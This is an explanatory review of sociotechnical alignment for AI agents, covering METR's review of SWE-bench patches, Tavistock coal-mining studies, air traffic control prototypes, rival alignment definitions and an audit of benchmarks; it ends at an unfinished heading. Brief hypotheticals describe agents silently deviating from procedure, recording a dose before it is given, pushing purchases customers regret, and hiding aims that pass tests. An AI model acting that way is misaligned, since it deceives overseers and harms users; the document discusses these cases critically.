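# Measuring the sociotechnical alignment of AI agents in operational settings

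## Background: agents, operators, institutions and requirements

Sociotechnical alignment is the degree to which an AI agent, working with its operators and under its institution's rules, meets the requirements of the setting where it is used. Some writers use the term differently. An agent can score well in testing and still do badly on this measure, and researchers have counted how often this happens in software development.

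SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An agent proposes a change to the code, and automated tests check whether it works. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's shared code, reviewed 296 changes written by agents. Nearly all of these had passed the tests, and the maintainers did not know which changes came from a machine. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that their projects had merged. Some of the agents' changes left the original problem unsolved or broke something elsewhere. Others worked, but the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions, and somebody would have had to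 maintain it.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, cautions against treating the result as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer, which human contributors usually get. Better prompting might also fix many of the faults, and the newest model in the sample dates from 2025. The result is relevant to how much a maintainer can learn from a test score.

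The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a medical system, simpler than an AI agent, that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The system was about as accurate as human specialists under controlled conditions, but it proved unusable in clinics in Thailand for social and environmental reasons that its evaluators discovered only in the field.

### Models, agents and alignment

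An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over several steps, choosing actions and responding to their results with limited human direction. Most current agents are built around a model, a large neural network that has learned from data to turn an input, such as a written request, into an output. Others use hand-written rules or a search procedure to choose actions instead.

A model by itself only produces outputs. The scaffold is everything that developers build around it to make it an agent: the standing instructions in its prompt, its memory, the tools it can use, and the interface people use to watch and stop it. The same model can behave quite differently in two scaffolds, so METR's results may not hold for scaffolds other than the one it tried.

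A model is usually called aligned if it behaves as its developers or users intend. Developers commonly train for this by having people or other models judge sample answers, then training the model to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. They can then test the model by grading its answers to a fixed set of questions. This procedure leaves out the setting where the model will be used, such as a hospital ward or a software project whose maintainer has set rules for contributors. A model may do exactly what its user intends even though the user's employer forbids it, or may give a correct answer in a form that the staff on shift cannot use.

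### Machines and work in the coal mines

The word "sociotechnical" is much older than AI agents and comes from research on British coal mining. The research began when Ken Bamforth, a former miner working at the Tavistock Institute, a social research centre in London, revisited his old colliery in South Yorkshire. In 1949 the industry was newly nationalised. Bamforth's colleague Eric Trist recalled in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981) that productivity was not rising in step with mechanisation, men were leaving for the factories, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20%.

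In *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting*, Trist and Bamforth (1951) examined the longwall method, which came in with mechanised mining. According to the summary in *The Designers' Perspective on Autonomous Mining Systems and Sociotechnology* (Lund, Johansson and Lööw, 2024), miners using the older "hand-got" method worked at the coal face in small groups that led themselves and gained experience of the whole mining cycle. The longwall method replaced these groups with teams of 40 to 50 men across three shifts. Each man had a specific task, the men worked far apart, and nobody could see the entire operation. Outside supervisors took over the coordination that the groups had handled themselves, and by Trist's account the supervision became coercive.

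Accounts differ on how much output suffered. Lund and colleagues write that productivity decreased, while Trist, who was there, writes that it lagged behind the new machinery. Neither account separates the effect of the machines from the effect of how managers had organized the men around them.

A later Tavistock study came closer to doing so. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwall faces in the same seam, at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and set of jobs. On the "conventional" face, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each with its own task and pay. On the "composite" face, 41 men formed a single group, shared one pay packet equally, and rotated among tasks and shifts by a scheme of their own.

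On the conventional face, groups of men made extra work for each other by doing what their pay rewarded. Cuttermen were paid by the yard, so they did not mind leaving some coal for the next shift to dig out. The fillers, who shovelled the coal on to a conveyor and propped the roof, thought mostly about tonnage and little about the men who had to move the conveyor forward after them. This extra work took up a quarter of all working time at that face. It almost vanished on the composite face, because a man who left a mess might have to deal with it himself on a later shift.

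| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Absence, share of possible shifts | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Production cycles running late at the end of the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Output, share of the face's estimated potential | 67% | 95% |

The two faces were not perfectly matched. The conventional face had thinner coal and worse haulage, so Trist and colleagues judged each face against its own potential. The worse haulage explains part of the gap in output, and nobody assigned the men to the faces at random. Even so, an engineer who tested only the cutting machines would have found nothing to explain why one face ran late on most days and the other hardly ever did.

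In *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, Allsop and Wray conclude that self-governing groups in British mines survived mechanisation and other new technologies, as well as changes of payment system. The groups lost their autonomy permanently only when full automation arrived together with surveillance.

The Tavistock researchers studied what they called socio-technical systems, in which people, technology and organisation produce a result together. Their design principle, joint optimisation, was that designers should choose the technology and the organisation of work together, because choosing the best technical or social arrangement on its own makes the whole system perform worse than it could. Later accounts, including *An intelligent sociotechnical systems (iSTS) framework* (Xu and Gao, 2024), often trace this principle to the 1951 paper. Trist, however, described the original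 aim as finding the "best match" between the social and technical sides. His colleague Fred Emery recast this as joint optimisation during a Norwegian project on industrial democracy in the 1960s.

Xu and Gao also point out that the theory's early practitioners designed the social side of work around machines and processes that stayed fixed. A coal-cutter, for example, never took over part of the supervisor's job. This is harder to do with an AI agent, which can make its own decisions and whose output may be hard to predict or explain, so the division of labour between person and machine can also change.

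### The air traffic controller's task

Air traffic controllers work under unusually explicit requirements. A controller is responsible for a sector, a defined block of airspace, and gives the pilots in it clearances, which are instructions to climb, descend or turn that they must follow. Software already predicts flight paths and warns controllers of possible conflicts. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), it does not suggest how to resolve those conflicts, and the controller still makes the decisions.

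New trainees at NATS, the main British provider of air traffic control, spend five months on a basic course, where they control simulated traffic in a fictional sector. Instructors grade them on safety, controlling, planning, coordination, communication and "human factors", which includes resilience after a mistake. Trainees must keep aircraft either 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. If one aircraft has to climb through the level of another that is crossing its path, the controller can stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft and let it continue once the two have passed.

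Good air traffic control requires more than keeping aircraft the minimum distance apart. Trainees learn to give clearances that will keep aircraft separated even if no further instruction follows. Suppose two aircraft are converging at the same level, still far apart, and the controller plans to turn one of them in two minutes. By the standard of the course, the controller has not ensured separation, even if the aircraft never come close. Their safety depends on an instruction that the controller has yet to send, over a frequency that may be busy, to a pilot who may be slow to respond.

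Before an aircraft crosses into a neighbouring sector, the controllers on either side of the boundary agree on the point of transfer and the level at which it will arrive. An aircraft that arrives at the wrong level creates extra work for someone else, as the cuttermen's leftover coal did, but here that work may involve other aircraft already in the way.

The *operator* is a person who works with, supervises or takes over from the agent during operations. If an agent handled an air traffic sector, its operator would be the controller on duty beside it. The *institution* is the body that sets the rules and is accountable for the result, which here means NATS as the employer and, above it, the Civil Aviation Authority as the regulator. An *institutional requirement* is a demand from a law, regulator, employer, procedure or professional standard, such as the rule that controllers use the phraseology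 in the official radio manual.

The *operational setting* is the tasks, people, rules, equipment and conditions in which the agent works. For a sector, it includes the traffic and weather, the radar and radio, and the habits of controllers in adjacent sectors. The National Academies use the term "context of use" for much the same thing and recommend studying it through field observation and interviews with the people who do the work. A *requirement* is a condition that must hold in that setting, stated precisely enough to test, such as "Every aircraft leaves the sector at its agreed level."

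Developers turn requirements into a specification, a written statement of what the agent must do. *Verification* is checking that the agent meets its specification. If the specification requires aircraft to stay 5 miles or 1,000 feet apart at all times, a tester can run the agent through simulated traffic and measure the distances. *Validation* is checking that the specification describes what the setting needs. For that, the tester has to ask the controllers, who will say that the distances are only part of what they mean by safety. The prototype agents that Carvell and colleagues tested, for example, kept all their aircraft separated but still received an unsatisfactory grade for safety.

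### What the operator and the institution want

People who work alongside an AI system need to see what it and their colleagues have done and what is left to do, and they need a say in what happens to its output. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) derives these needs from decades of research on job design, and adds that people should not be left with only the marginal tasks. *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (Herrmann, 2024) calls for ways to interrupt or adjust part of an AI process without shutting down all of it.

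A controller needs to see the agent's next clearances on screen early enough to object, and to be able to take back one aircraft while leaving the rest with the agent. The traffic should also form patterns the controller recognises, because someone taking over a sector with traffic already moving through it has little time to understand an unfamiliar plan. *Fail-safe* clearances are especially important during a takeover, since they keep the aircraft apart while the controller is still assessing the situation. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a planned evaluation in which instructors review an agent's solutions for human-likeness and operational acceptability, as well as safe separation.

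As an institution, NATS needs traffic to flow efficiently and neighbouring sectors to receive what they agreed to. It must also be able to show the regulator that whoever controls the aircraft is competent. For human trainees, British regulation already sets training objectives, an official document groups them by type of control, and NATS maps them to skills that an instructor can observe in a simulator, such as identifying separation problems. An agent doing the controller's job would be subject to requirements written for people.

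Operators and institutions both want aircraft kept apart, but they can disagree about how. An employer has reason to want every sector worked by the same procedure, while a controller facing a line of thunderstorms wants latitude to depart from it. Written rules also don't fully describe the work. Herrmann observes that management's regulations take effect only as far as they find their way into everyday practice, and that practice runs largely on conventions that groups have developed to coordinate with one another. An agent may therefore surprise the controller in the next sector by following the manual to the letter, or breach the manual by copying local habit. Its developers need to consult both controllers and rule-makers before they can say which behaviour is correct.

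## What sociotechnical alignment means

An agent that surprises people in the next sector by following the manual exactly is aligned under some definitions of sociotechnical alignment and misaligned under others. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) points out that alignment is a relation between two things. A definition therefore has to specify what should match what.

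Some researchers use "sociotechnical alignment" to mean that a language model matches the values of a society. Others mean that the staff, machines and procedures in a control room suit one another, or that the goals of a population of people and programs do not clash. For an agent in an operational setting, alignment is better defined as matching the requirements of that setting.

### Socially desirable behaviour

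Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, use the term for the challenge of "specifying, modeling, and evaluating socially desirable AI behavior across social contexts". They work in natural language processing, the field that studies language models, and they think their colleagues are vague about what "socially desirable" means. They want every study to state four things:

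- the *alignment target*, which is the behaviour wanted from the system, such as avoiding toxic language;
- the *normative concept* that makes this behaviour desirable, which may be a value (equality), a norm attached to a role or situation (disclosing sources) or a moral judgement (lying is wrong);
- the *alignment methodology*, meaning how the researchers model and test the behaviour;
- the *theoretical framework*, usually from social science, that justifies these choices for the people concerned.

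The air traffic course can supply all four. The target is fail-safe clearances. The normative concept is a norm, since the college teaches trainees to work this way and instructors mark them down when they don't. The methodology is the instructors' grading. For a framework, a researcher could use the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of social norms, which Dönmez and Falenska recommend. In this account, people follow a norm because they see others following it, believe that others expect them to follow it, and anticipate approval or disapproval.

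To see how often researchers are this explicit, Dönmez and Falenska searched 37,260 abstracts published between 2022 and 2025 in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive. They narrowed these to 1,089 using keywords, then to 790 by removing off-topic clusters. Three annotators read the remaining titles and abstracts and kept the 281 papers that dealt with text and had a sociotechnical focus. They then labelled the behaviour each paper aimed at, and the most common label was "underspecified".

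The largest group, 75 papers, treats alignment as optimising for people's recorded preferences. Another 66 concern values, morals or culture, 45 measure bias, and 32 deal with safety constraints. Many papers don't make clear whose judgements count or how far the results generalise. The word "values" can mean written statements, signals inferred from human feedback, or directions in a model's internal activations.

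The "underspecified" count probably overstates the problem, because the annotators saw only titles and abstracts, and a paper may define its target later. The finding is firmer for values, morals and culture, where Dönmez and Falenska read every paper closely. The review covers only English-language work from one archive. Its filter also removed clusters on medical text and code generation, which might well have included papers about actual workplaces.

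The bigger difficulty for an agent at work is that a study could state all four things without mentioning an operator or an employer. Dönmez and Falenska's framework makes the choice of norms visible, but they also say it cannot decide which norms should govern a system.

### A match between AI system, operator and organisation

In *The Missing Variable*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) start from industrial safety. They define socio-technical alignment (STA) as the degree of "harmonious interaction and shared objective function" among an AI system, its human operator and the organisation's processes. They propose adding STA to the equation engineers use for risk.

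That equation, which Kaplan and Garrick proposed in 1981, describes risk as a set of triplets:

R = {⟨s₁, f₁, c₁⟩, …, ⟨sₙ, fₙ, cₙ⟩}

Each triplet has a scenario *s*, its likelihood *f* and its consequences *c*. One might be a hydrogen leak that nobody notices, expected once in 10,000 refuellings, with burns to two workers. Flehmig and colleagues put their variable in front of the set:

R = STA × {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}

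STA can take any value above 0, up to and including 2. Below 1, good alignment reduces the risk. At 1 it has no effect, and above 1 misalignment amplifies the risk. The value depends on three components:

STA = f(STA_tech, STA_human, STA_org)

Here *f* is a function and no longer a likelihood. The technical component covers transparency, such as whether the developers explain the system's task and limits. The human component covers the operator's competence, knowledge and trust in the system. The organisational component covers safety culture and training. STA falls below 1 only if all three are aligned.

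Flehmig and colleagues apply the idea to bunkering (fuelling) ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI system predicts whether leaking hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration in 200 seconds. Its warning gives operators time to act before an automatic emergency shutdown. They consider two designs, one with almost no safeguards around the AI system and one that adds a monitor for the system and a check on its input data.

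The second design looks safer under the traditional equation because the AI system misses fewer leaks. Flehmig and colleagues argue that the additions may also do harm. Operators may not understand a badly explained monitor, and the job now demands more skill. Someone also has to decide what happens when the AI system, the monitor and the operator disagree. The argument is good, but the equation adds little to it.

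A set of triplets is not a number, so multiplying it by 1.5 has no defined meaning. Flehmig and colleagues say only that the multiplication sign "indicates interaction". The obvious fix, multiplying each likelihood by STA, can give impossible values if the likelihoods are probabilities. For example, a probability of 0.6 and an STA of 2 would give 1.2. The fix also scales every scenario by the same amount, including a pipe that cracks for reasons unrelated to training or transparency. The range is also odd, because with this fix the worst organisation can only double its risk, while the best can cut it almost to nothing. Flehmig and colleagues do not explain the upper limit.

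They also leave the combining function open, and the choice of function can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the technical and organisational components score 0.4 each, but the operators are untrained and score 1.4. The average is 0.73, which would indicate a resilient system, while the worst of the three scores is 1.4, which would indicate a dangerous system. The rule that all three must be aligned excludes the simple average, but many other functions satisfy it.

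Multiplying by STA can also count the same factor twice. An estimate of how often operators ignore a warning already reflects their training, so multiplying by a high STA because the training is poor would count it again. This mistake is easy to make in the bunkering case, where Flehmig and colleagues describe misalignment as changing the probabilities of events in the traditional analysis. They accept that the old equation can include such factors as hidden variables, but worry that analysts will neglect them. A checklist of human and organisational factors to consider when estimating each likelihood would address that worry without a new multiplier.

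The case study does not compute STA for either design, so it cannot show which is riskier. Flehmig and colleagues say that the case study is not a formal validation and that they deliberately simplified the variable. They also say that the data and expertise needed to assess its components may be hard to find, and that they do not know how to weight the components. Their literature review was targeted, so it does not establish that every existing method has the same gap.

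### Low conflict among the goals of many agents

In *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) measure misalignment across a population that can include people, companies and AI systems. They adapted a model of public controversy that estimates how likely two randomly chosen people are to disagree. Their version estimates how likely two randomly chosen agents are to have incompatible goals.

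The calculation is done separately for each "problem area", such as grocery shopping. Each agent *i* has one goal there and a weight *wᵢ* between 0 and 1 for how much it matters to that agent. The conflict *c(i, j)* is the probability that the goals of agents *i* and *j* are incompatible. For *n* agents, the misalignment in area *p* is

M(p) = [1 / n(n − 1)] × Σ c(i, j) × √(wᵢ × wⱼ)

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different agents. The overall score is the average of M(p) across the problem areas. Zero means no conflict. If a large population divides evenly between two incompatible goals that everyone cares about fully, the score is about 0.5, and with four such goals it is about 0.75.

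One worked example involves a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommendation program. With values the researchers chose for illustration, the three score 0.09 on groceries, where the customer wants a quick order and gets one. They score 0.42 on household goods, where the program pushes late-night purchases the customer regrets. The average is 0.26, but separate scores are useful because the same parties can agree on one matter and clash on another.

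The second example is a scenario from the driving simulator CARLA, in which a pedestrian unexpectedly appears in front of an autonomous vehicle. The problem areas are eight kinds of event that a CARLA competition penalises, from hitting a pedestrian to failing to yield. Kierans and colleagues took the vehicle's weights from the competition's penalties and estimated the pedestrian's. Avoiding a collision with a pedestrian has a weight of 0.50 for the vehicle and 0.99 for the pedestrian, while keeping an appropriate speed has weights of 0.30 and 0.01. The vehicle and the pedestrian share the goal of avoiding all eight events, but their ways of doing so may conflict, so the researchers tried several levels of conflict.

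They simulated populations of 1,000 vehicles and pedestrians in different proportions. Misalignment was greatest when the two groups were equal in size, but it stayed low almost throughout, even at maximum conflict. Putting the published weights into the formula gives a peak of about 0.11. Pedestrian collisions alone would score about 0.35, but the formula averages them with seven other matters that the pedestrian cares much less about.

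The same calculation gives little weight to a single institution, such as a regulator. Suppose 99 people and programs share a goal that is wholly incompatible with the regulator's, and all 100 parties care fully about their goals. The score is 0.02, because a random pair seldom includes the regulator. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out power and hierarchy, and that it gives a snapshot of goals that may change. The model also doesn't measure skill, so a vehicle with failing brakes gets the same score as one with good brakes if their goals are the same.

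### Meeting the requirements of a role and setting

The most useful definition of sociotechnical alignment for an agent at work is the degree to which the agent, together with its operators and institution, meets the requirements of its operational setting. No single work states the definition in this form, but its parts come from philosophy, learning theory and the study of organisations.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should meet the standards appropriate to their social role rather than satisfy somebody's preferences. Preferences change, differ between contexts and may be objectionable. An air traffic controller's job, for example, sometimes includes refusing the direct route a pilot prefers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that much existing training already applies role-based standards, since the people who rate a model's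 answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than whether they would personally like to read it.

A role has many standards, and an agent may do well on most of them and fail one. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, illustrate the problem with a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. The car can improve its average score by predicting more exactly where people drive on a wide, empty road, even while it gets worse at avoiding rare hazards. They propose replacing the single score with a collection of requirements. Each has a loss ℓ, which measures how badly the system *h* does, a distribution D of situations to test it in, and a threshold τ for what is acceptable. The quantity to minimise is the probability of violating a requirement drawn from the collection T:

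P₍ℓ, D, τ₎∼T [ average of ℓ(h, x) over situations x from D > τ ]

Once the car imitates people well enough, imitating them better does not raise its score, so better imitation cannot make up for hitting obstacles. The test can also give hazards heavy weight, even if they are rare on the road.

The result is still one number. If there are 100 equally likely requirements and an agent violates one, it scores 0.01, whether that requirement concerns radio phraseology or keeping aircraft apart. The NATS course is stricter because a candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass. Keeping the results separate, as the course does, suits safety-critical work better.

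Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also prove how much testing is enough to show that a system's success extends to requirements that were not in its training. Their proof assumes that testers can draw new requirements at random. Their simplest method needs about 3,500 requirements to estimate the gap to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The practical part of the NATS course has 39 objectives, and they were not chosen at random. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's way of structuring requirements is easier to apply in a workplace than their guarantee. They leave open how to choose requirements that capture what people want.

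Their framework assesses a trained system by itself, whereas Herrmann says that a socio-technical system should fit its immediate organisational environment and meet demands imposed from outside, within limits that people can understand. The organisation must also help its staff to meet those demands. For example, a rule that a controller must approve every clearance is of little use if clearances arrive faster than anyone can read them.

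Sociotechnical alignment is a property of the whole arrangement, including the agent's scaffold, the staff on duty, the rules and the traffic. If untrained operators cause a requirement to go unmet, the arrangement is not aligned with its setting, even if the agent did nothing wrong.

### Four hard cases

The four definitions give different verdicts on the same agents.

| Agent | Socially desirable behaviour | Match of AI, operator and organisation | Low conflict among goals | Requirements of the setting |
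|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a faulty procedure to the letter | Depends on the norm chosen | Unclear | Aligned | Meets the rule, fails its purpose |
| Keeps aircraft apart by routes no controller can anticipate | Depends on the norm chosen | Misaligned | Aligned | Not aligned if a controller must take over |
| Has the right aims and too little skill | Depends on the target | Possibly aligned | Aligned | Not aligned |
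| Moves unchanged to a unit with other procedures | Needs a new assessment | Needs a new assessment | Needs a new assessment | Needs a new assessment |

Suppose a unit has redrawn its airspace but its manual still gives the old transfer level. The agent delivers every aircraft at that level, and the controller in the next sector has to move each one. By obeying an institutional requirement, the agent has defeated the need behind it. The goal-conflict score is still close to zero, because everybody wants orderly traffic.

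A human controller would probably telephone the next sector. *The Specification Paradox* (2026) describes the same difference in software, where experienced developers may question contradictory requirements, while AI systems may produce a plausible implementation of a flawed specification. The agent should report the problem, and the unit should fix the procedure. If the agent quietly switched to a better level, the next sector would no longer know what to expect and nobody would correct the manual.

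Falcon, one of the prototypes that Carvell and colleagues tested, searches for efficient flight paths. Its assessor found it unsatisfactory for both controlling and safety. Carvell and colleagues say Falcon's solutions were further from the techniques the college teaches because it tends to produce highly optimised paths rather than orderly, repeatable ones.

The definition of Flehmig and colleagues fits this case, because an operator who cannot follow the plan is poorly matched to the machine. Under the requirements definition, unfamiliar routes are a serious fault if a controller ever has to take over. They might be harmless in a sector that never returned to human control, provided neighbouring sectors received their traffic as agreed. The assessment planned in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* includes "interpretability", which covers standard phraseology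 and logical coherence, as a dimension separate from safety.

An agent can have exactly the right objective but too little skill. For example, it might misjudge how fast heavy aircraft climb. Such an agent conflicts with nobody's goals. It could score well on STA if its developers are open about the weakness and the operators know how to compensate, since its errors would appear in the likelihoods instead. The requirements definition is based on the result, so the arrangement may still pass if the operators catch the errors in time. Otherwise it fails for lack of capability.

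An agent can become misaligned when it moves to a new unit, even if the agent itself doesn't change. The new unit may use different transfer levels, or may expect the controller to do a job that the old unit left to the agent. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) notes that people's goals and values change over time, which can also make an aligned agent misaligned. Some of what matters for alignment is outside the model. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) gives the examples of workflow, accountability and the work of noticing and correcting mistakes. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "context alignment" for matching a system's capacities to its role and environment. All four definitions can account for the move, but only if somebody repeats the assessment at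 the new unit.

### How it differs from neighbouring ideas

*Intent alignment* is the usual sense of alignment in machine learning, and *SPEAR* (2026) calls it necessary but increasingly insufficient for agents that plan and use tools. For example, a hurried nurse may ask an agent to record a dose as given before giving it. An agent that complies follows the nurse's intention but breaks the hospital's rule.

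*Capability* is what an agent can do. An agent always needs some, but how much depends on the work and on who is there to help. An agent that handles only light traffic may be good enough for a quiet sector with an attentive controller, while a much more capable agent may fail there if the controller cannot follow what it is doing.

*Usability* concerns how easily people can work with the agent. It is the source of many requirements, but it cannot replace the others. For example, a controller may find an agent pleasant to use and easy to interrupt even though it delivers aircraft to the next sector at the wrong level, which causes problems for someone who never sees the interface.

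*Legal compliance* covers only what the law requires. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act addresses the performance of high-risk systems through measures such as accuracy, robustness and consistency, and does not explicitly require an agent to behave as people expect. These measures suit a program that sorts labelled images better than an agent whose task has no fixed answer. An agent could therefore comply with the article and still be of no use to the staff.

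In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) define *socioaffective alignment* as how an AI system behaves within the social and psychological world that it and its user create together, where each influences the other. They contrast this focus on the relationship with the wider sociotechnical view of institutions, markets and governance. The requirements definition overlaps with both because it includes the operator. For example, a controller's growing attachment to an agent is a socioaffective matter, but it becomes a sociotechnical one when the controller stops making required checks.

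### Does every shortfall become misalignment?

A requirement has a threshold, so an agent that takes an aircraft two miles further than necessary has not failed unless the setting demands a shorter route. This answers the objection that the definition makes "misaligned" another word for "not good enough". The objection does apply to a view that Jha and colleagues call Task Reliability, under which a system is misaligned to the extent that its output falls short of the most competent output possible in any respect. By that standard, almost every system would be misaligned.

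The objection is still partly right, because a clumsy agent and one that pursues the wrong objective can fail the same requirement. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) separates these two problems. Its framework for military AI has five criteria. One is alignment, meaning consistency with commanders' goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement. Another is "justified confidence", which includes reliable performance. The other three are governance, data readiness and human readiness.

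Separating them is useful because the remedies differ. More skill would help the clumsy agent but could make an agent with the wrong objective more dangerous. As Jha and colleagues explain, researchers who worry about AI systems taking control may object to work that makes models more reliable unless it comes with specific countermeasures. A report of a failed requirement should therefore include the likely cause. An agent that meets every requirement could still have hidden aims, since passing shows that the agent and its operators did what the setting required under the test conditions.

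### Fitting a bad institution

The harder objection is that an agent may fit an institution that nobody ought to serve. A retailer may want its agent to push late-night purchases that customers regret, and an agent that does this well meets the retailer's requirements. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) distinguishes alignment with the goals of a system's operator (direct alignment) from alignment with the goals of society (social alignment). Social alignment takes account of harm to outsiders, and it can fail because operators break existing social norms or because a new capability causes harm that no norm yet covers.

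The requirements definition gives some protection against the first kind of failure, because the employer is only one source of requirements. If the retailer's instructions break consumer law, the agent cannot satisfy both, and the assessment should report the conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would go further and have all relevant stakeholders, including the customers, negotiate and agree on the standards for each role. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) similarly requires legitimate human authority over collective objectives and acceptable risks.

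Agreement can also be misleading. Van Lier and colleagues distinguish social acceptance from ethical acceptability, since people may accept a technology because they lack information or have no realistic alternative. Workers who fear for their jobs may accept an agent that monitors everything they do, and the law may allow it.

In such a case the agent can be highly aligned with its setting, and an honest assessor would report that. Sociotechnical alignment describes how well an arrangement meets its requirements and, like efficiency, does not imply approval. Test results cannot show whether the requirements are fair to the people who bear the consequences.

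## Why tests of the model alone cannot settle the question

Most alignment tests cover only the model, yet researchers and developers cite the scores as evidence about systems in use. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues argue in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* that the scores alone cannot support such claims.

### The argument

They write the behaviour of a deployed system as

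B = f(M, S, C)

M is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. S is the scaffold. C is the context of deployment, which includes the users, the kind of task and the arrangements for oversight. The argument has four steps:

1. What a deployed system does depends on M, S and C together.
2. S and C differ between deployments, even when M is the same.
3. A test of M alone gives the same result whatever S and C turn out to be.
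4. The result therefore cannot show how a particular deployment will behave, unless S and C stay fixed or make no difference.

Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if the available data would look the same whichever value it had. Behaviour in deployment is non-identifiable when all the data come from tests of the model alone.

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical clinical systems built on the same model. The first passes each question straight to the model and returns its first reply, so it answers a question about a drug interaction as asked. The second has a scaffold that makes the model ask for the patient's history, current medication and allergies before it recommends anything. Given the same question, it lists the missing information and makes no recommendation until someone supplies it. Both systems would get the same score on a test of the model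 alone.

The example does not show which system is better, because that depends on the requirements of the setting. A pharmacist with time to spare might want the questions, while a doctor in an emergency might not. A test of the weights also omits these requirements.

Step 3 needs a small correction, because nobody can test a language model without giving it some prompt and some way to reply. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) describes every benchmark score as a joint outcome of the model and its harness (another word for scaffold). On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with another, Claude Code. A "model score" is therefore f(M, S₀, C₀), where S₀ and C₀ are the conditions the tester chose, and the practical question is whether the result holds under other conditions.

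### Four levels of evidence

Vishwarupe and colleagues want every claim about alignment to state the level at which its evidence was collected. They distinguish four:

- *Model level*: properties that come from training, such as the training objective.
- *Response level*: the quality of outputs to fixed inputs, such as whether answers are true or follow instructions.
- *Interaction level*: how the system behaves over an exchange with people, such as whether it asks about an ambiguous request or helps to repair a misunderstanding.
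- *Deployment level*: how the system works inside an organisation, with its policies, oversight and division of responsibility.

Models are usually tested on set questions, which provides response-level evidence. For example, an air traffic agent might answer 500 questions about separation rules correctly. A tester would need interaction-level evidence to learn whether the agent asks a controller which aircraft they mean when an instruction is unclear, and deployment-level evidence to learn whether the sector runs properly when the agent and controller work a shift together.

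### What sixteen benchmarks measure

Vishwarupe and colleagues audited 16 benchmarks to find out which levels current tests reach. They began with ten influential benchmarks that bear on interaction. Five mainly grade responses, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are truthful. A sixth, WildBench, takes its tasks from real conversations. The other four involve interaction. One of these, τ-bench, scores whether an agent follows a company's policies while using tools and dealing with a customer. The researchers added JudgeBench, a test of models that grade other models, as a control, and later added five more well-known benchmarks to check whether their first selection had skewed the result.

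Two trained coders, neither of them an author, read the papers and documentation for each benchmark. They scored it on eight dimensions: 0 if the benchmark did not measure the property, 1 if it did so partly or incidentally, and 2 if it measured the property explicitly. Every score above zero needed a supporting passage from the source. Counting up the published scores gives this picture:

| Dimension | What the benchmark would have to measure | Scored 1 or 2 | Scored 2 |
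|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Handling of incomplete or ambiguous requests | 6 of 16 | 1 |
| Steerability | The user's control over how the system reaches its answer | 1 | 0 |
| Verification support | Help for the user in checking the output | 0 | 0 |
| Context retention | Keeping track of earlier turns | 7 | 4 |
| Grounding | Building and repairing shared understanding | 6 | 2 |
| Repair burden | Who does the work of correcting errors | 2 | 1 |
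| Personalisation | Adapting to a particular user's needs | 2 | 1 |
| Workflow realism | Policies, review and authority | 11 | 1 |

The coders agreed on 120 of the 128 scores. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correction matters because nearly three quarters of the final scores are zero, so two coders would often agree by chance.

None of the 16 benchmarks received credit for verification support, though the two coders disagreed about HELM, a broad collection of tests. One gave it a 1 because it includes measures of explanation. The other objected that those measures serve researchers rather than users, and the rule for settling disagreements favoured the lower score.

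Benchmarks built from real conversations were not always realistic tests. Chatbot Arena, where people chat with two models and choose between them, earned some credit on four dimensions, but Arena-Hard, which uses prompts filtered from Chatbot Arena, earned credit on only one. WildBench draws on more than a million real conversations but grades a single reply to each task against a checklist. More benchmarks built in the same way would add evidence at the same level.

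Researchers have measured verification support outside the 16 benchmarks in the audit. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a score for whether a model's justification helps people tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They give equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a rater who accepts everything cannot do well just because the model is usually right. Benchmark builders could therefore fill the gap that the audit found.

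### The same instructions, three models

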